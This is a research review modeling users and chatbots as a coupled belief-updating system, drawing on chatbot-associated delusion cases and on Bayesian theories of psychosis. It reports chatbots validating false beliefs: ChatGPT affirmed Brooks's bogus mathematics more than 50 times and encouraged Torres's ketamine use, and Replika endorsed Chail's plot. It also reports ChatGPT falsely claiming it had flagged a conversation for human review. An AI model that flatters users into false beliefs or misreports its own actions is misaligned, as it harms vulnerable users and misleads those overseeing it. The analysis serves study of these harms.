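# Modeling user and chatbot as a coupled belief-updating system

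## What does it mean to treat a user and a chatbot as one system?

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT computes each reply from the text of the conversation so far. Since 2025, journalists, psychiatrists and lawyers have described people who became convinced of false things during long conversations with chatbots, such as that they had made a great mathematical discovery or that the chatbot was conscious. One family of explanations treats the person and the chatbot as a single system in which each one's next message depends on the other's last. The question is when this loop strengthens a false belief.

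Allan Brooks's case is unusually well documented because he gave reporters his entire conversation history. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a syndicated New York Times investigation from August 2025, recounts it. Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT in May 2025 to explain the number pi. The conversation drifted to physics, and when he vaguely criticized how scientists model the world, ChatGPT called his comment "incredibly insightful." Over the next 21 days and some 300 hours, they developed a supposed new mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's payments. Brooks had doubts and asked more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and ChatGPT said yes every time. He wrote to security agencies, and when almost nobody wrote back, ChatGPT told him the findings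 were too serious. He then described the work to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which put the chance of its being true at "approaching 0%." He confronted ChatGPT, which conceded the point after a long exchange, and he stopped believing in the discovery.

A model of this case has to explain how a sceptic became certain, and why asking for reality checks, as a sensible person would, did not help him. His objections seem to have strengthened the belief. In Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), an NPR report, Brooks recalls protesting that he had not even finished high school and being told that this gave him a unique perspective. The experts' silence and Gemini's verdict, which did shake him, both came from outside the conversation.

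The Times reporters gave excerpts of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, fewer than 20 messages at a time, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had each write the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, whichever part of the conversation they were given. Gemini had rejected the story when Brooks presented all of it in an opening message, but it went along with the story when given a conversation already under way. The comparison is loose, because Brooks was already doubtful when he wrote to Gemini and may have used a different version. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a chatbot has a fixed opinion that it gives to whoever asks.

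Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using ChatGPT for office tasks in early 2025 and within weeks believed that he was trapped in a false universe, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026). On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Longreads (2025) quotes what ChatGPT wrote to him about the world: "It was built to contain you. But it failed."

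### Evidence and agreement

Most of the models start from Bayes' rule, the rule of probability theory for revising a belief on new evidence. A person's *credence* in a claim is how probable she takes it to be, from 0 to 1, and her odds are that credence divided by her credence in the claim's denial. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by this ratio to get the new ones. On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes an addition:

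log-odds after = log-odds before + log(likelihood ratio)

Chandra and colleagues' simulations use evidence that has a probability of 3/5 if one hypothesis is true and 2/5 if the other is, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If someone starts with a credence of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, one piece of evidence for a hypothesis raises the odds to 1.5 to 1, which is a credence of 1.5/2.5, or 60%. A second, independent piece raises the odds to 2.25 to 1 and the credence to about 69%, and twelve in the same direction take it past 99%. Even a sceptic who starts with a credence of one in a million passes 50% after 35 such pieces.

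All this depends on the ratio being right. If a chatbot would have written "yes, this is real" whether or not the mathematics was sound, the reply is as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, its likelihood ratio is 1, and it should move nobody. Suppose that a person in Brooks's position started at even odds and credited each of fifty reassurances with a ratio of 1.5, as if they came from fifty independent referees. His odds would end at about 640 million to one. At the correct ratio they would still be even. (The 1.5 is an illustration; nobody has measured what weight Brooks gave to each reply.)

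*Sycophancy* is the usual name for a chatbot's tendency to agree with or validate what the user says, true or not. Developers can cause it unintentionally. After a language model has learned to predict text, they tune it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's replies and training makes highly rated kinds of reply more probable. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which raters preferred answers that matched their own beliefs, regardless of accuracy. A rater who cannot check a claim about number theory can still tell whether the answer is agreeable, so agreeable answers can earn high ratings even when nobody has checked whether they are true. In April 2025, a month before Brooks asked about pi, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT so flattering that users complained, and within days the company said it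 had withdrawn that version. The measured rate of sycophancy in current chatbots depends a good deal on the test.

### Delusion and "AI psychosis"

Psychiatrists use the word *delusion* more narrowly than newspapers do. The DSM-5-TR, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, defines delusions as fixed beliefs that conflicting evidence does not change. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 defines them similarly and adds that the belief is not normal in the person's culture. Both definitions depend on how the belief responds to evidence, so a person may be badly and confidently wrong without meeting either one.

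Brooks may not meet this standard, since he gave up his belief soon after a second chatbot contradicted it. The professionals who looked at his case disagreed. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript for the Times, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features" and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without trouble. The therapist he began seeing that July did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional.

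The popular label "AI psychosis" hides disagreements of this sort. It is not a recognised diagnosis. Psychosis also includes hallucinations and disorganised thinking, but Au Yeung and colleagues note that reports of chatbot cases rarely feature either. The reports mostly describe delusions, more often grandiose than persecutory. The label covers both people who fell ill for the first time and people whose existing illness got worse. It also implies that AI is the cause, which nobody has established, so Au Yeung and colleagues write "AI-associated psychosis" instead.

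The models mostly leave out the clinical question of whether a person would give up a false belief when shown contrary evidence. Chandra and colleagues define a *delusional spiral* as a run of conversation in which the user's credence in a false claim keeps rising, so their definition depends only on the direction in which the belief changes. A model could therefore be right about spirals and still not explain why some people, unlike Brooks, keep believing after somebody corrects them.

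### The coupled system

In its general form the system needs two equations, one for each party:

bₜ₊₁ = F(bₜ, rₜ)

rₜ = G(mₜ, hₜ)

Here bₜ is the user's credence in some claim at round t, mₜ is the message the user then writes, hₜ is the conversation up to that point, and rₜ is the chatbot's reply. F determines the user's next belief from the old belief and the reply. For a Bayesian user whose belief is expressed in log-odds, F adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the user assigns to rₜ. G determines the chatbot's reply from the message and the conversation so far. Either function may involve chance, so two conversations with the same opening can end very differently.

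What couples the equations is that mₜ expresses bₜ. People tell chatbots what they think, or let it show in what they ask. Writing m(bₜ) for the message that a given belief leads to, and putting the second equation into the first, gives

bₜ₊₁ = F(bₜ, G(m(bₜ), hₜ))

and the old belief now appears twice. It acts directly, as the user's starting point, and it acts again through the reply, which the user takes for news from outside. Older beliefs have a further route, because the messages that expressed them are still sitting in hₜ. That record can be longer than it looks. In February 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory that carries material from one chat into the next, so opening a new chat no longer guaranteed a fresh start.

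G does not require the chatbot to hold a view of its own. When modelers speak of a chatbot's "belief", they mean what its messages express, and the Brooks transcript gives a good reason not to assume more. In *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, Nolan (2025) describes an example that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found near the end of the transcript. After Brooks realised what had happened, ChatGPT repeatedly wrote that it had flagged the conversation for human review. These messages fit that point in the conversation, but ChatGPT had flagged nothing, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that it had no means of doing so.

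The models specify F and G differently. In Chandra and colleagues' version, each round has four steps. First, the user voices an opinion with a probability equal to her credence in it. The chatbot then privately draws some facts relevant to the question. Next, it chooses something to report, either impartially or to support the opinion the user just voiced. Finally, the user updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. The chatbot does not aim to persuade her of any particular claim, so if she ends up certain of a falsehood, that certainty arose from the exchange.

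A user's messages help determine the chatbot's replies. Studying only the user misses this because it treats the replies as given, like the text of a newspaper. Brooks would then look like a man who had a great deal of favorable testimony and believed it, or like one who was strangely bad at weighing evidence, and either description would leave out how his own messages helped shape that testimony. A fixed stream of replies also can't explain how one chatbot could lead two users to opposite conclusions, as a sycophantic chatbot should if the users start out leaning opposite ways.

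Testing the chatbot alone is no better. A tester who sends single questions in fresh chats keeps hₜ empty, and would have recorded Gemini's "approaching 0%" as a success. The chatbots that sustained Brooks's belief already had his conversation in context. A long script of prewritten messages is more realistic, but it can't reflect how the replies would change a user's beliefs, so it leaves out the more excited message she would have written next.

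In simulation, Chandra and colleagues can remove the link from the user's opinion to the chatbot's replies. They compared their sycophantic chatbot with one that made random claims as often as the first gave sycophantic replies. Among simulated users who took every reply to be impartial, the random claims misled some, but the sycophantic chatbot brought more to 99% confidence in the falsehood at every rate above zero. One random error may push a user toward the false belief, but the next is as likely to push her back, whereas a sycophantic reply supports whichever belief she currently leans toward. The comparison isolates what the loop adds under the model's rules, but it doesn't measure how much the loop added for Brooks or Torres.

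Au Yeung and colleagues hypothesize that, in real conversations, user and chatbot each push the other's messages further toward a false belief. They call this *bidirectional belief amplification* and contrast it with the largely one-way influence of a social media feed. The contrast may be too sharp, since feeds also adapt to what people click on, but a feed does not generate new arguments in response to what its reader just said.

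The rival view is that the chatbot may only shape the content of a delusion that would have developed anyway. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a case that could fit either view. A man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis, and then for advice about himself. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania and became convinced that his method of predicting the stock market would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT's replies consistently supported the idea. Seven months after leaving hospital he was well and working full time. Østergaard takes the case to support the claim that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. Yet first manic episodes often come in early adulthood without any chatbot, and mania could itself have caused the heavy use. An abstract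 of one patient's history cannot settle which came first, but records of who introduced each idea, and when, might help settle it.

### How many cases there are

The largest public collection of cases belongs to the Human Line Project, a Canadian organization that gathers accounts and chat logs from people affected and their families. It had almost 300 cases in late 2025, according to Chandra and colleagues. In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports almost 450 cases from 31 countries as of June 2026, with most cases involving ChatGPT. Etienne Brisson, the project's founder, says that only about 5% of the conversations began with someone looking for therapy. He also warns of selection bias, because people choose to submit their stories. The increase may be due as much to publicity as to a rise in the number of spirals, and ChatGPT may account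 for most cases largely because it is popular.

Court filings are another partial record. Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025) collects the complaints in seven suits filed against OpenAI on November 6, 2025, including Brooks's. Some plaintiffs are survivors, and others are families of people who died by suicide. The complaints are allegations, and they cover only cases in which someone found a lawyer.

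The only estimate for a whole user base comes from OpenAI. In a post titled *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025), OpenAI estimated that around 0.07% of weekly users have conversations that show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 560,000 people a week. It had over 900 million by June 2026, so if the share has not changed, the number is now about 630,000. No one outside OpenAI has checked the figure, and OpenAI cautioned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement could change it considerably.

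OpenAI's figure of 560,000 is not a count of people whom ChatGPT made ill. Psychosis and mania occur in every population, so a service with 800 million users will have many who were unwell before they started using it. The estimate could also miss people like Brooks, whose messages for most of three weeks were about mathematics and encryption. Determining whether chatbots add to the total would require knowing how often the same signs appear in comparable people who do not use them, and OpenAI's figure does not include that comparison.

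## How do Bayesian and predictive-processing theories explain delusions?

According to *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* (Sterzer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), Hemsley and Garety published the first explicitly Bayesian analysis of delusions in 1986. Like that analysis, most later theories suppose that a person with a delusion combines old beliefs with new evidence much as anyone does, but gives one or the other the wrong weight. A model of a chatbot user needs numbers for those weights, and this research is the obvious place to look for them. But almost all the patients studied had schizophrenia, and many had been ill for years, so the findings may not apply well to a man like Brooks.

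### Prediction, error and precision

Most of the recent theories belong to *predictive processing* (also called predictive coding), a general account of perception and learning. On this account the brain holds a model of the world in levels, with edges and sounds near the bottom and objects, situations and other people's intentions near the top. Each level sends a prediction to the level below. The lower level compares the prediction with the signals that arrive and sends back the difference, the *prediction error*. The higher level then revises its estimate to reduce the error. The size of the revision depends on *precision*, the reliability that the brain assigns to a signal or an expectation. In mathematical terms, precision is one divided by the variance:

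new estimate = old estimate + k × (signal − old estimate)

k = precision of signal ÷ (precision of signal + precision of old estimate)

Suppose a driver expects her engine to be at 90 °C, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The variance is 4 and the precision is 0.25. Her gauge reads 110 °C, but its standard deviation is 4 degrees, so its precision is only 0.0625. Then k is 0.0625/0.3125, or 0.2, and the error of 20 degrees moves her estimate by 4 degrees, to 94 °C. If she wrongly assumes the gauge has a standard deviation of 1 degree, k rises to 0.8 and her estimate rises to 106 °C. She would also arrive at 106 °C if she judged the gauge correctly but was too unsure of her expectation, giving it a standard deviation of 8 degrees instead of 2.

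These two mistakes produce the same estimate but very different confidence. The precision of the new estimate is the sum of the precisions of the expectation and the gauge reading, so the driver who overrates her gauge ends up with a standard deviation of 0.9 degrees, and the driver with the loose expectation ends up with 3.6. Without either mistake, it would have been 1.8. A weak prior (an expectation with low precision) can therefore explain how someone arrives at a strange idea. But by itself it leaves the person less sure than she ought to be, whereas people hold delusions with great certainty.

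Adams, Stephan and colleagues (2013), in *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis*, use the example of a car's temperature warning light to show how overrated evidence can lead to something that looks like paranoia. The light is too sensitive and flashes at the slightest fluctuation. The owner takes the car to a garage, where the mechanics find nothing wrong, but the light keeps flashing. He begins to suspect that the mechanics missed the fault, and then to doubt the guide that recommended them. Each suspicion is reasonable if he trusts the light, but he seems irrational to anyone who hasn't seen it flash. He overestimates the light's reliability, and careful reasoning about engines or garages won't expose that mistake.

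### Three places for the fault

Fletcher and Frith (2009), in *Perceiving is believing*, proposed that hallucinations and delusions come from one underlying abnormality in how prediction errors update beliefs. In their account, the brain signals a prediction error when nothing surprising has happened. A stranger's cough or a car's number plate then seems to matter, and the person attends to and learns from events that others ignore. The world feels changed and coincidences stand out, a state psychiatrists call delusional mood. A delusion provides a single explanation for these coincidences. Other researchers reached a similar view by studying dopamine, which they thought marked ordinary events as important, or salient, when released in excess.

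Some of the support comes from ketamine, which can induce abnormal prediction errors in healthy volunteers. (Torres was taking ketamine while he talked to ChatGPT, so the effects of the drug and the conversation are hard to separate.) Other evidence comes from illusions. Most people who look into the hollow back of a mask see an ordinary face bulging towards them, because they so strongly expect faces to be convex. Adams and colleagues note that people with schizophrenia are less prone to this illusion during acute illness. This fits the idea that their expectations have less influence on what they see.

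Weak priors alone don't explain why delusions persist, because a person with weak priors should change her mind with every new piece of evidence. Adams and colleagues suggest that the brain compensates by forming a belief to explain the steady stream of errors, and that this belief acquires high precision because it has so much to account for. Sterzer and colleagues extend this idea to two levels, with weak low-level perceptual priors and abnormally strong abstract beliefs above them. The strong beliefs then shape perception to fit the delusion, which could explain why delusions are often still malleable early in an illness and become fixed later. Sterzer and colleagues add that other people may come to seem unreliable, so that a delusion survives or even grows stronger when they try to refute it.

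Almost any result would fit the two-level theory, because experimenters can attribute a weak prior to a perceptual task and a strong prior to a conceptual one. Sterzer and colleagues recognize this problem and ask for experiments that measure both levels in the same patients and could prove the theory wrong. *The promise of layer-specific neuroimaging for testing predictive coding theories of psychosis* describes even the general theory's empirical fate in humans as "not yet decided."

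*Circular inferences in schizophrenia* (Jardri and Denève, 2013) proposes that the brain in schizophrenia counts the same information more than once. Signals travel both up and down the brain's hierarchy, and most long-range connections are excitatory. A sensation that raises an expectation at a higher level could therefore return as if it were independent prior knowledge. Inhibition normally cancels these returning signals. When it fails, the brain counts the same information again and treats a belief as evidence for itself, which Jardri and Denève call *circular inference*. If the repeated information is sensory evidence, people form expectations that match what they see. If it is a prior expectation, it changes what they perceive.

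The mathematics is simple for someone who fully trusts both the evidence and her prior knowledge:

log-odds of the answer = (1 + 2αₛ) × log-odds from evidence + (1 + 2αₚ) × log-odds from prior

Here αₛ is the number of times the evidence redundantly recirculates, and αₚ is the same number for the prior. Each is doubled because the repeats contaminate both upward and downward signals. When both are zero, this is Bayes' rule. When αₛ is 1, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 counts three times, so someone who started at 50% ends at 77% instead of 60%.

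Jardri, Duverne and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia*, tested the idea on 25 patients and 25 healthy controls. On each of 240 trials, the participant saw two baskets, whose sizes showed how much a fisherman preferred each of two lakes. Two lakes of 50 fish then replaced the baskets, with red and black fish in opposite proportions. The fisherman had caught a red fish, and the participant marked on a scale how likely it was to have come from each lake.

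However much a person trusts the fish, each extra unit of log-odds in the evidence should add at most one unit to her answer. When the two lakes were nearly alike, patients' answers moved by much more than that, as if they had counted the same fish several times. The circular model also fitted the answers far better than its rivals. On a standard score that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better, it scored 1,220, compared with 5,293 for a model that only reweighted the two sources and 8,464 for plain Bayes.

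Patients over-counted the evidence much more than controls did, and among patients this over-counting correlated with the severity of delusions at 0.61. With at most 25 patients, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. Patients also gave less weight to the baskets, which looks like the weak prior of the earlier theories. But participants had to remember the baskets, and those with poorer working memory gave them less weight, so forgetting may explain some of the apparent weak prior. The circular model also outperformed the alternatives for controls, which suggests that moderate double counting is normal.

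### Beads, pictures and advice

Researchers have most often tested these ideas with the *beads task*. The participant sees two jars, one with, say, 85% red beads and 15% green, and the other with the reverse. The experimenter draws beads from one of them, and the participant asks for more until she feels able to name the jar. People with schizophrenia tend to decide after fewer beads than healthy people do, which is called *jumping to conclusions*. Deciding early can be reasonable, since with these jars one red bead justifies a credence of 85% and two in a row justify 97%. A harder version uses jars of 60% and 40%, so each bead has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the same as the evidence in Chandra and colleagues' simulations.

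In another version of the task, participants keep drawing beads and revise their estimate after each one. Adams and colleagues report that delusional patients were more willing than others to change their minds when a bead of the other color appeared. This fits the idea that these patients give too much weight to whatever they have just seen, but it makes it harder to use the beads task to explain why delusions last.

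Baker, Konova and colleagues (2019), in *A distinct inferential mechanism for delusions in schizophrenia*, doubted that the classic beads task measures reasoning. People who misunderstand the instructions, feel hurried or have general cognitive difficulties also stop drawing beads early. Wrong answers usually carry no penalty, and a quick guess ends a dull session sooner. Earlier studies had also failed to find that patients with more severe delusions draw fewer beads.

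Baker and colleagues gave 24 patients and 21 controls a version of the beads task with money at stake. Each participant had $30, paid 30 cents for each bead and lost $15 for naming the wrong jar. The session lasted at least half an hour however fast they guessed, and they had to complete practice trials and a comprehension quiz. Before the first bead and after each one, they estimated the probability that the beads came from a given jar.

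Patients with more severe delusions drew more beads, the opposite of what jumping to conclusions would suggest. Their estimates also relied more on beliefs they had formed from the first few beads. Presumably, people who give later beads little weight need more of them to feel sure. After adjusting for the severity of delusions, Baker and colleagues did find the familiar group difference, with patients drawing fewer beads than controls. This difference was associated with lower socioeconomic status, and preliminary evidence linked it to how people valued the money. Hasty decisions may therefore be common among people with schizophrenia but have little to do with their delusions. Baker and colleagues' sample was small, but *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal are related to psychosis proneness* also reports that psychosis-prone people held unusually firmly to their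 first beliefs.

Baker's result fits better with another well-known finding, the *bias against disconfirmatory evidence*. Moritz and Woodward showed participants a picture one fragment at a time and asked them to rate several interpretations after each fragment. A drawing of a mermaid might first look like a fish. As the mermaid emerged, patients with schizophrenia lowered their rating of the fish less than healthy people and other psychiatric patients did. But Kaliuzhna, Chambon and colleagues (2012) point out in *Belief Revision and Delusions* that the patients' ratings of the mermaid rose just as fast as everyone else's, so the patients had noticed the new evidence and used it. Perhaps, with as many as nine interpretations to rate, they paid less attention to the ones that no longer mattered.

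Kaliuzhna and colleagues then tried a task closer to conversation. Thirty patients and 30 controls answered 35 questions about dates, such as when Marilyn Monroe died. They later saw each question again with another person's answer beside their own, and could revise theirs. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it outright), controls averaged 0.39 and patients 0.54. Most of the time, participants either kept their own date or switched completely to the other person's. Patients switched completely 45% of the time and controls 28%. Patients with worse delusions took more advice, and advice-taking accounted for about a fifth of the variation in patients' delusion scores.

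This is hard to reconcile with a general inability to revise beliefs, though a question like the year Monroe died doesn't bear on anyone's identity. When participants felt confident of their first answer, both groups mostly ignored the advice, and the patients did so no more than the controls. However, the comparison is based on only 32 people.

*Taking others into account* (2021) reports nearly the opposite. 35 patients and 40 controls guessed the color of the next marble from a jar, using their own sample and the guesses of four other people, who also indicated how confident they were. Patients over-counted their own sample and gave too little weight to the others' guesses, and over-counting was associated with more severe psychotic symptoms. The results may differ because the marble task set direct experience against testimony, whereas a half-remembered date is also something a person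 once heard or read. This distinction matters for chatbots because someone who reads a reply as another person's opinion might discount it, while someone who treats it as a result she has seen for herself might count it several times.

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) apply this research to chatbots. They argue that people with psychosis may be at particular risk from agreeable replies because they jump to conclusions, perhaps by giving new information too much weight. The conflicting experiments make this argument less certain. If Baker and colleagues are right, people with the most severe delusions would be swayed most by beliefs they formed early in a conversation, and a correction days later would have little effect.

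### The two-factor theory

According to *two-factor theory*, the main competitor, one misplaced weight is not enough to cause a delusion. An abnormal experience supplies the delusion's content, and a separate failure to evaluate beliefs stops the person from rejecting it. Langdon and Coltheart, as summarized by Kaliuzhna and colleagues, argue that the experience cannot be sufficient by itself. People who have lost a limb often still feel it but do not conclude that it is still there, and some patients with brain damage have experiences very like those of deluded patients but never become deluded.

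Max Coltheart, Peter Menzies and John Sutton put the theory into Bayesian terms in 2010. Their example was the Capgras delusion, the belief that an impostor has replaced a close relative. After certain brain injuries, a man may see his wife's face without the usual bodily response to someone familiar. The hypothesis that she is an impostor predicts the missing response much better than the hypothesis that she is his wife, so they think he reasons acceptably when he adopts it. His reasoning fails later, when he keeps the belief after friends and doctors have told him that she is his wife.

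Whether the patient's first step is acceptable depends on the prior. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds that an impostor has replaced his wife are one in a million, and that the missing response is a thousand times more probable if she has been replaced. The odds then rise to only one in a thousand, and a good Bayesian would still conclude that something was wrong with himself. The patient reaches odds of a thousand to one in favor of the impostor only if he ignores how unlikely the idea was to begin with. McKay therefore described the second factor as a bias towards explaining what one perceives, as if prior beliefs did not count.

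That makes the failure look much like a weak prior, and Sterzer and colleagues suggest that low prior precision could account for both factors, by distorting perception and by loosening the limits on how people explain it. The theories still differ over what happens to a person who has only one of the faults. Two-factor theory easily explains the amputee who knows that his arm is gone. It is harder to reconcile with the Monroe experiment, which shows that any failure to revise beliefs must be selective. Its defenders can limit the failure to beliefs that are personal or strongly held, and interviews with patients partly support this. In one study that Kaliuzhna and colleagues cite, 76 of 100 patients with delusions could offer no other explanation of their experiences. But until someone explains why those beliefs in particular escape revision, the second factor partly restates what needs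 explaining.

### What credence leaves out

A person can be 99% confident in a false claim without being deluded, as the diagnostic definitions imply. A further objection is that delusions involve much more than belief. They tend to be about persecution, grandeur, love or guilt, and seldom about anything the person is indifferent to. In *Everything is connected*, Adams, Vincent and colleagues (2022) cite evidence that anxiety helps cause persecutory beliefs, and observe that experiments often find no correlation between patients' updating parameters and their delusions. Emotion also affects healthy people's reasoning. In *Bayesian reasoning with emotional material in patients with schizophrenia*, 30 patients and 32 controls did the beads task with neutral and emotional material, and both groups deviated further from Bayes' rule with the emotional material.

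Adams and colleagues (2022) showed one way to include mood in a Bayesian model. They simulated an agent that guesses the color of a card 250 times with the help of an adviser, who is right 90% of the time if trustworthy and wrong 90% of the time if not. The agent treats its own decision to trust as a sign that the adviser is trustworthy. Trusting makes the agent more likely to be calm, distrusting makes it more likely to be angry, and whichever it does often becomes a habit. Each trial in effect brings a new adviser, so one adviser's dishonesty is no evidence against the next, but the habit of distrust carries over.

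Such an agent could become nearly certain of false beliefs if its senses were moderately unreliable and it was too confident in its own choices. Adding mood made this worse for beliefs about the adviser. No single parameter was both necessary and sufficient. The combination created what Adams and colleagues call "basins of attraction", regions of belief that the agent can't leave because contrary evidence is too weak. The agent could escape when they reduced its confidence in its own actions to imitate an antipsychotic drug. The simulation shows only that delusions could arise this way, but it answers the puzzle of the loosely held expectation, because the certainty comes from the agent's own repeated choices and doesn't require precise evidence.

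Sleep loss is harder to model. Au Yeung and colleagues describe users who gave up sleep to keep using the chatbot. They also mention occasional hallucinations during escalating use and sleep deprivation, though they call those reports anecdotal. A modeler could let a tired user's weights change from night to night, but the experiments discussed here don't establish the size or even the direction of that change.

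Attachment to a chatbot affects whether someone keeps talking to it as well as what she believes. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that lonely or socially anxious people may prefer a chatbot to human company and so lose chances to test their ideas on other people. People who feel close to a chatbot may also find it harder to tell when to doubt its replies. The evidence that affection itself changes beliefs is weak. In one study they cite, which used a general-knowledge task, a chatbot's perceived intelligence predicted changes in people's beliefs better than its perceived consciousness did.

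Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, objects to locating the delusion inside the user. She draws on the theory of distributed cognition, in which thinking can extend across a person and her surroundings. In the standard example, a man with Alzheimer's disease writes addresses in a notebook and consults it as others consult their memory, so the notebook is arguably part of his memory. Other people can also play this role, as when a long-married couple piece together a holiday that neither could recall alone. Osler argues that the coupling is tighter the more a person trusts the aid, the longer she uses it, the more it is tailored to her and the more freely information passes between them. A chatbot can meet all four of these conditions to a high degree.

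Osler's main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who in December 2021 told his companion on Replika, a chatbot app, that he was an assassin and meant to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot called him "well trained" and treated the plan as viable. He went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail had clinically diagnosed delusions and hallucinations, and the idea was his, so Osler does not claim that the chatbot planted it. She argues that the chatbot was both a tool he used to work out the story and a quasi-person who confirmed it, as a friend might confirm a memory. A notebook could have helped him work out the story but could not have confirmed it. She calls the result a *distributed delusion*, one that arises in the exchange and is sustained by both sides.

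A reader can accept most of this without accepting that the delusion literally extends beyond Chail's head. The coupled system's equations require only that his messages affect the replies and the replies affect him, and it is not clear what observation would show that the chatbot was part of his thinking and not just a strong influence on it. Osler's account is useful in practice because it lists what strengthens the coupling. A model could represent trust as the weight a user gives to replies, and personalization as how much those replies depend on the user's history. The sense of having a witness is harder to model, because counting it as extra evidence does not capture why someone might want the witness back.

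### Parameters for a model of conversation

Credence models can still represent how someone weighs what she reads, including when the weighing is bad. Bayes' rule leaves no freedom here once the user has judged the likelihood ratio, but the theories of delusion suggest a looser rule:

log-odds after = a × log-odds before + w × log(likelihood ratio)

The *evidence weight*, w, multiplies how far a piece of evidence moves the belief, and a is the corresponding weight on the belief she already had. A Bayesian sets both to 1. A weak prior means that a is below 1, so the person gradually forgets earlier evidence. With a at 0.9 and w at 1, an endless run of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises her credence to only about 98%, while a Bayesian's would keep approaching certainty. Modeling Baker's most delusional patients would require an a above 1, or a w that shrinks as evidence accumulates.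 The bias against disconfirmatory evidence requires two values of w, with the smaller one for evidence against the belief. Mood could change either weight over days or weeks. This account does not yet consider how the weights behave when the chatbot's replies depend on the user's belief.

Circular inference is difficult to tell apart from a large w, because counting a piece of evidence three times has the same effect as tripling its weight. Jardri and colleagues could separate the two only because their model does not let w exceed complete trust. In a conversation, they would be different mistakes. A user with a large w overrates each reply, while a user making circular inferences judges each reply sensibly but doesn't notice that it repeats what she said herself.

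Jardri and colleagues' measure of trust also differs from w in that it limits a source's total effect on a belief. If a user thinks a chatbot's verdict on her theory has a 64% chance of being right, the verdict should multiply the odds she gives the theory by at most 0.64/0.36, or about 1.8, however emphatic it is. Merely repeating the verdict should not raise that limit.

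## Can an agreeable chatbot mislead a user who reasons perfectly?

The theories of delusion locate the fault in the weight a person gives to new evidence or to her existing beliefs. Two models published in 2026 leave both weights at 1, the Bayesian value. The user in these models applies Bayes' rule correctly and can still become sure of something false. Her only mistake is to treat the chatbot as an impartial source. How much harm this does depends on how the chatbot agrees with her, which differs between the models more than their similar conclusions suggest.

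### Evidence drawn from the user's own guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat sycophancy as a sampling problem. An impartial chatbot would draw its examples from the world as it is, while a sycophantic one draws them as if the user's guess were right. If a user says that a coin probably favors heads, the sycophantic chatbot in effect gives her results from a coin that does favor heads. Some of those results will still be tails, so not every reply supports her guess.

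Write p(h) for the user's credence in a hypothesis h. She names one hypothesis, h\*, choosing each with a probability equal to her credence in it. The chatbot then draws a piece of evidence d with probability p(d | h\*), which is how probable d would be if h\* were true. She takes d for ordinary evidence about the world and updates:

new credence in h = p(d | h) × p(h) ÷ Σ p(d | h′) × p(h′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses, and it is the overall probability that she gave to seeing d. Now take many users who start with the same beliefs. To find their average new credence, multiply the expression above by how often d actually turns up, then add over every possible d. Since the chatbot draws from whichever hypothesis each user named, d turns up with probability Σ p(d | h\*) × p(h\*). This is the same sum as the denominator, so the two cancel:

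average new credence in h = Σ p(d | h) × p(h) = p(h)

The last sum runs over the possible pieces of evidence, whose probabilities under h add up to 1, so the average credence is the same as it was before anyone spoke to the chatbot. The same argument applies to every later round.

Suppose a user gives 10% credence to a false hypothesis and 90% to a true one, and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the value Chandra and colleagues chose. She names the false hypothesis 10% of the time, and the evidence then favors it with probability 0.6. When she names the true one, the evidence favors the false one with probability 0.4. Overall, the evidence favors the false hypothesis 42% of the time, raising her credence in it to 14.3%, and favors the true one 58% of the time, lowering that credence to 6.9%. Her average credence in the false hypothesis is therefore still 10%, compared with 9.85%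 if the chatbot were impartial, so a single round does very little harm.

Individual users can be misled even though the average credence doesn't change. Batista and Griffiths argue that a user who keeps receiving evidence sampled from her own hypothesis becomes more confident in it, just as honest evidence would make her more confident in the truth. This conclusion holds even if she changes her mind between rounds, as their model allows, although their argument as stated seems to require her to name the same hypothesis every time. At every step, each possible reply turns up exactly as often as she expects. Her whole conversation is therefore as probable as if someone had picked one hypothesis at the outset, with probabilities equal to her initial credences, and drawn all the evidence from it. A Bayesian who receives such evidence for long enough becomes certain of the hypothesis behind it.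 So of the users who start with 10% credence in a falsehood, 10% end up certain of it and 90% end up certain of the truth, which leaves the average credence at 10%.

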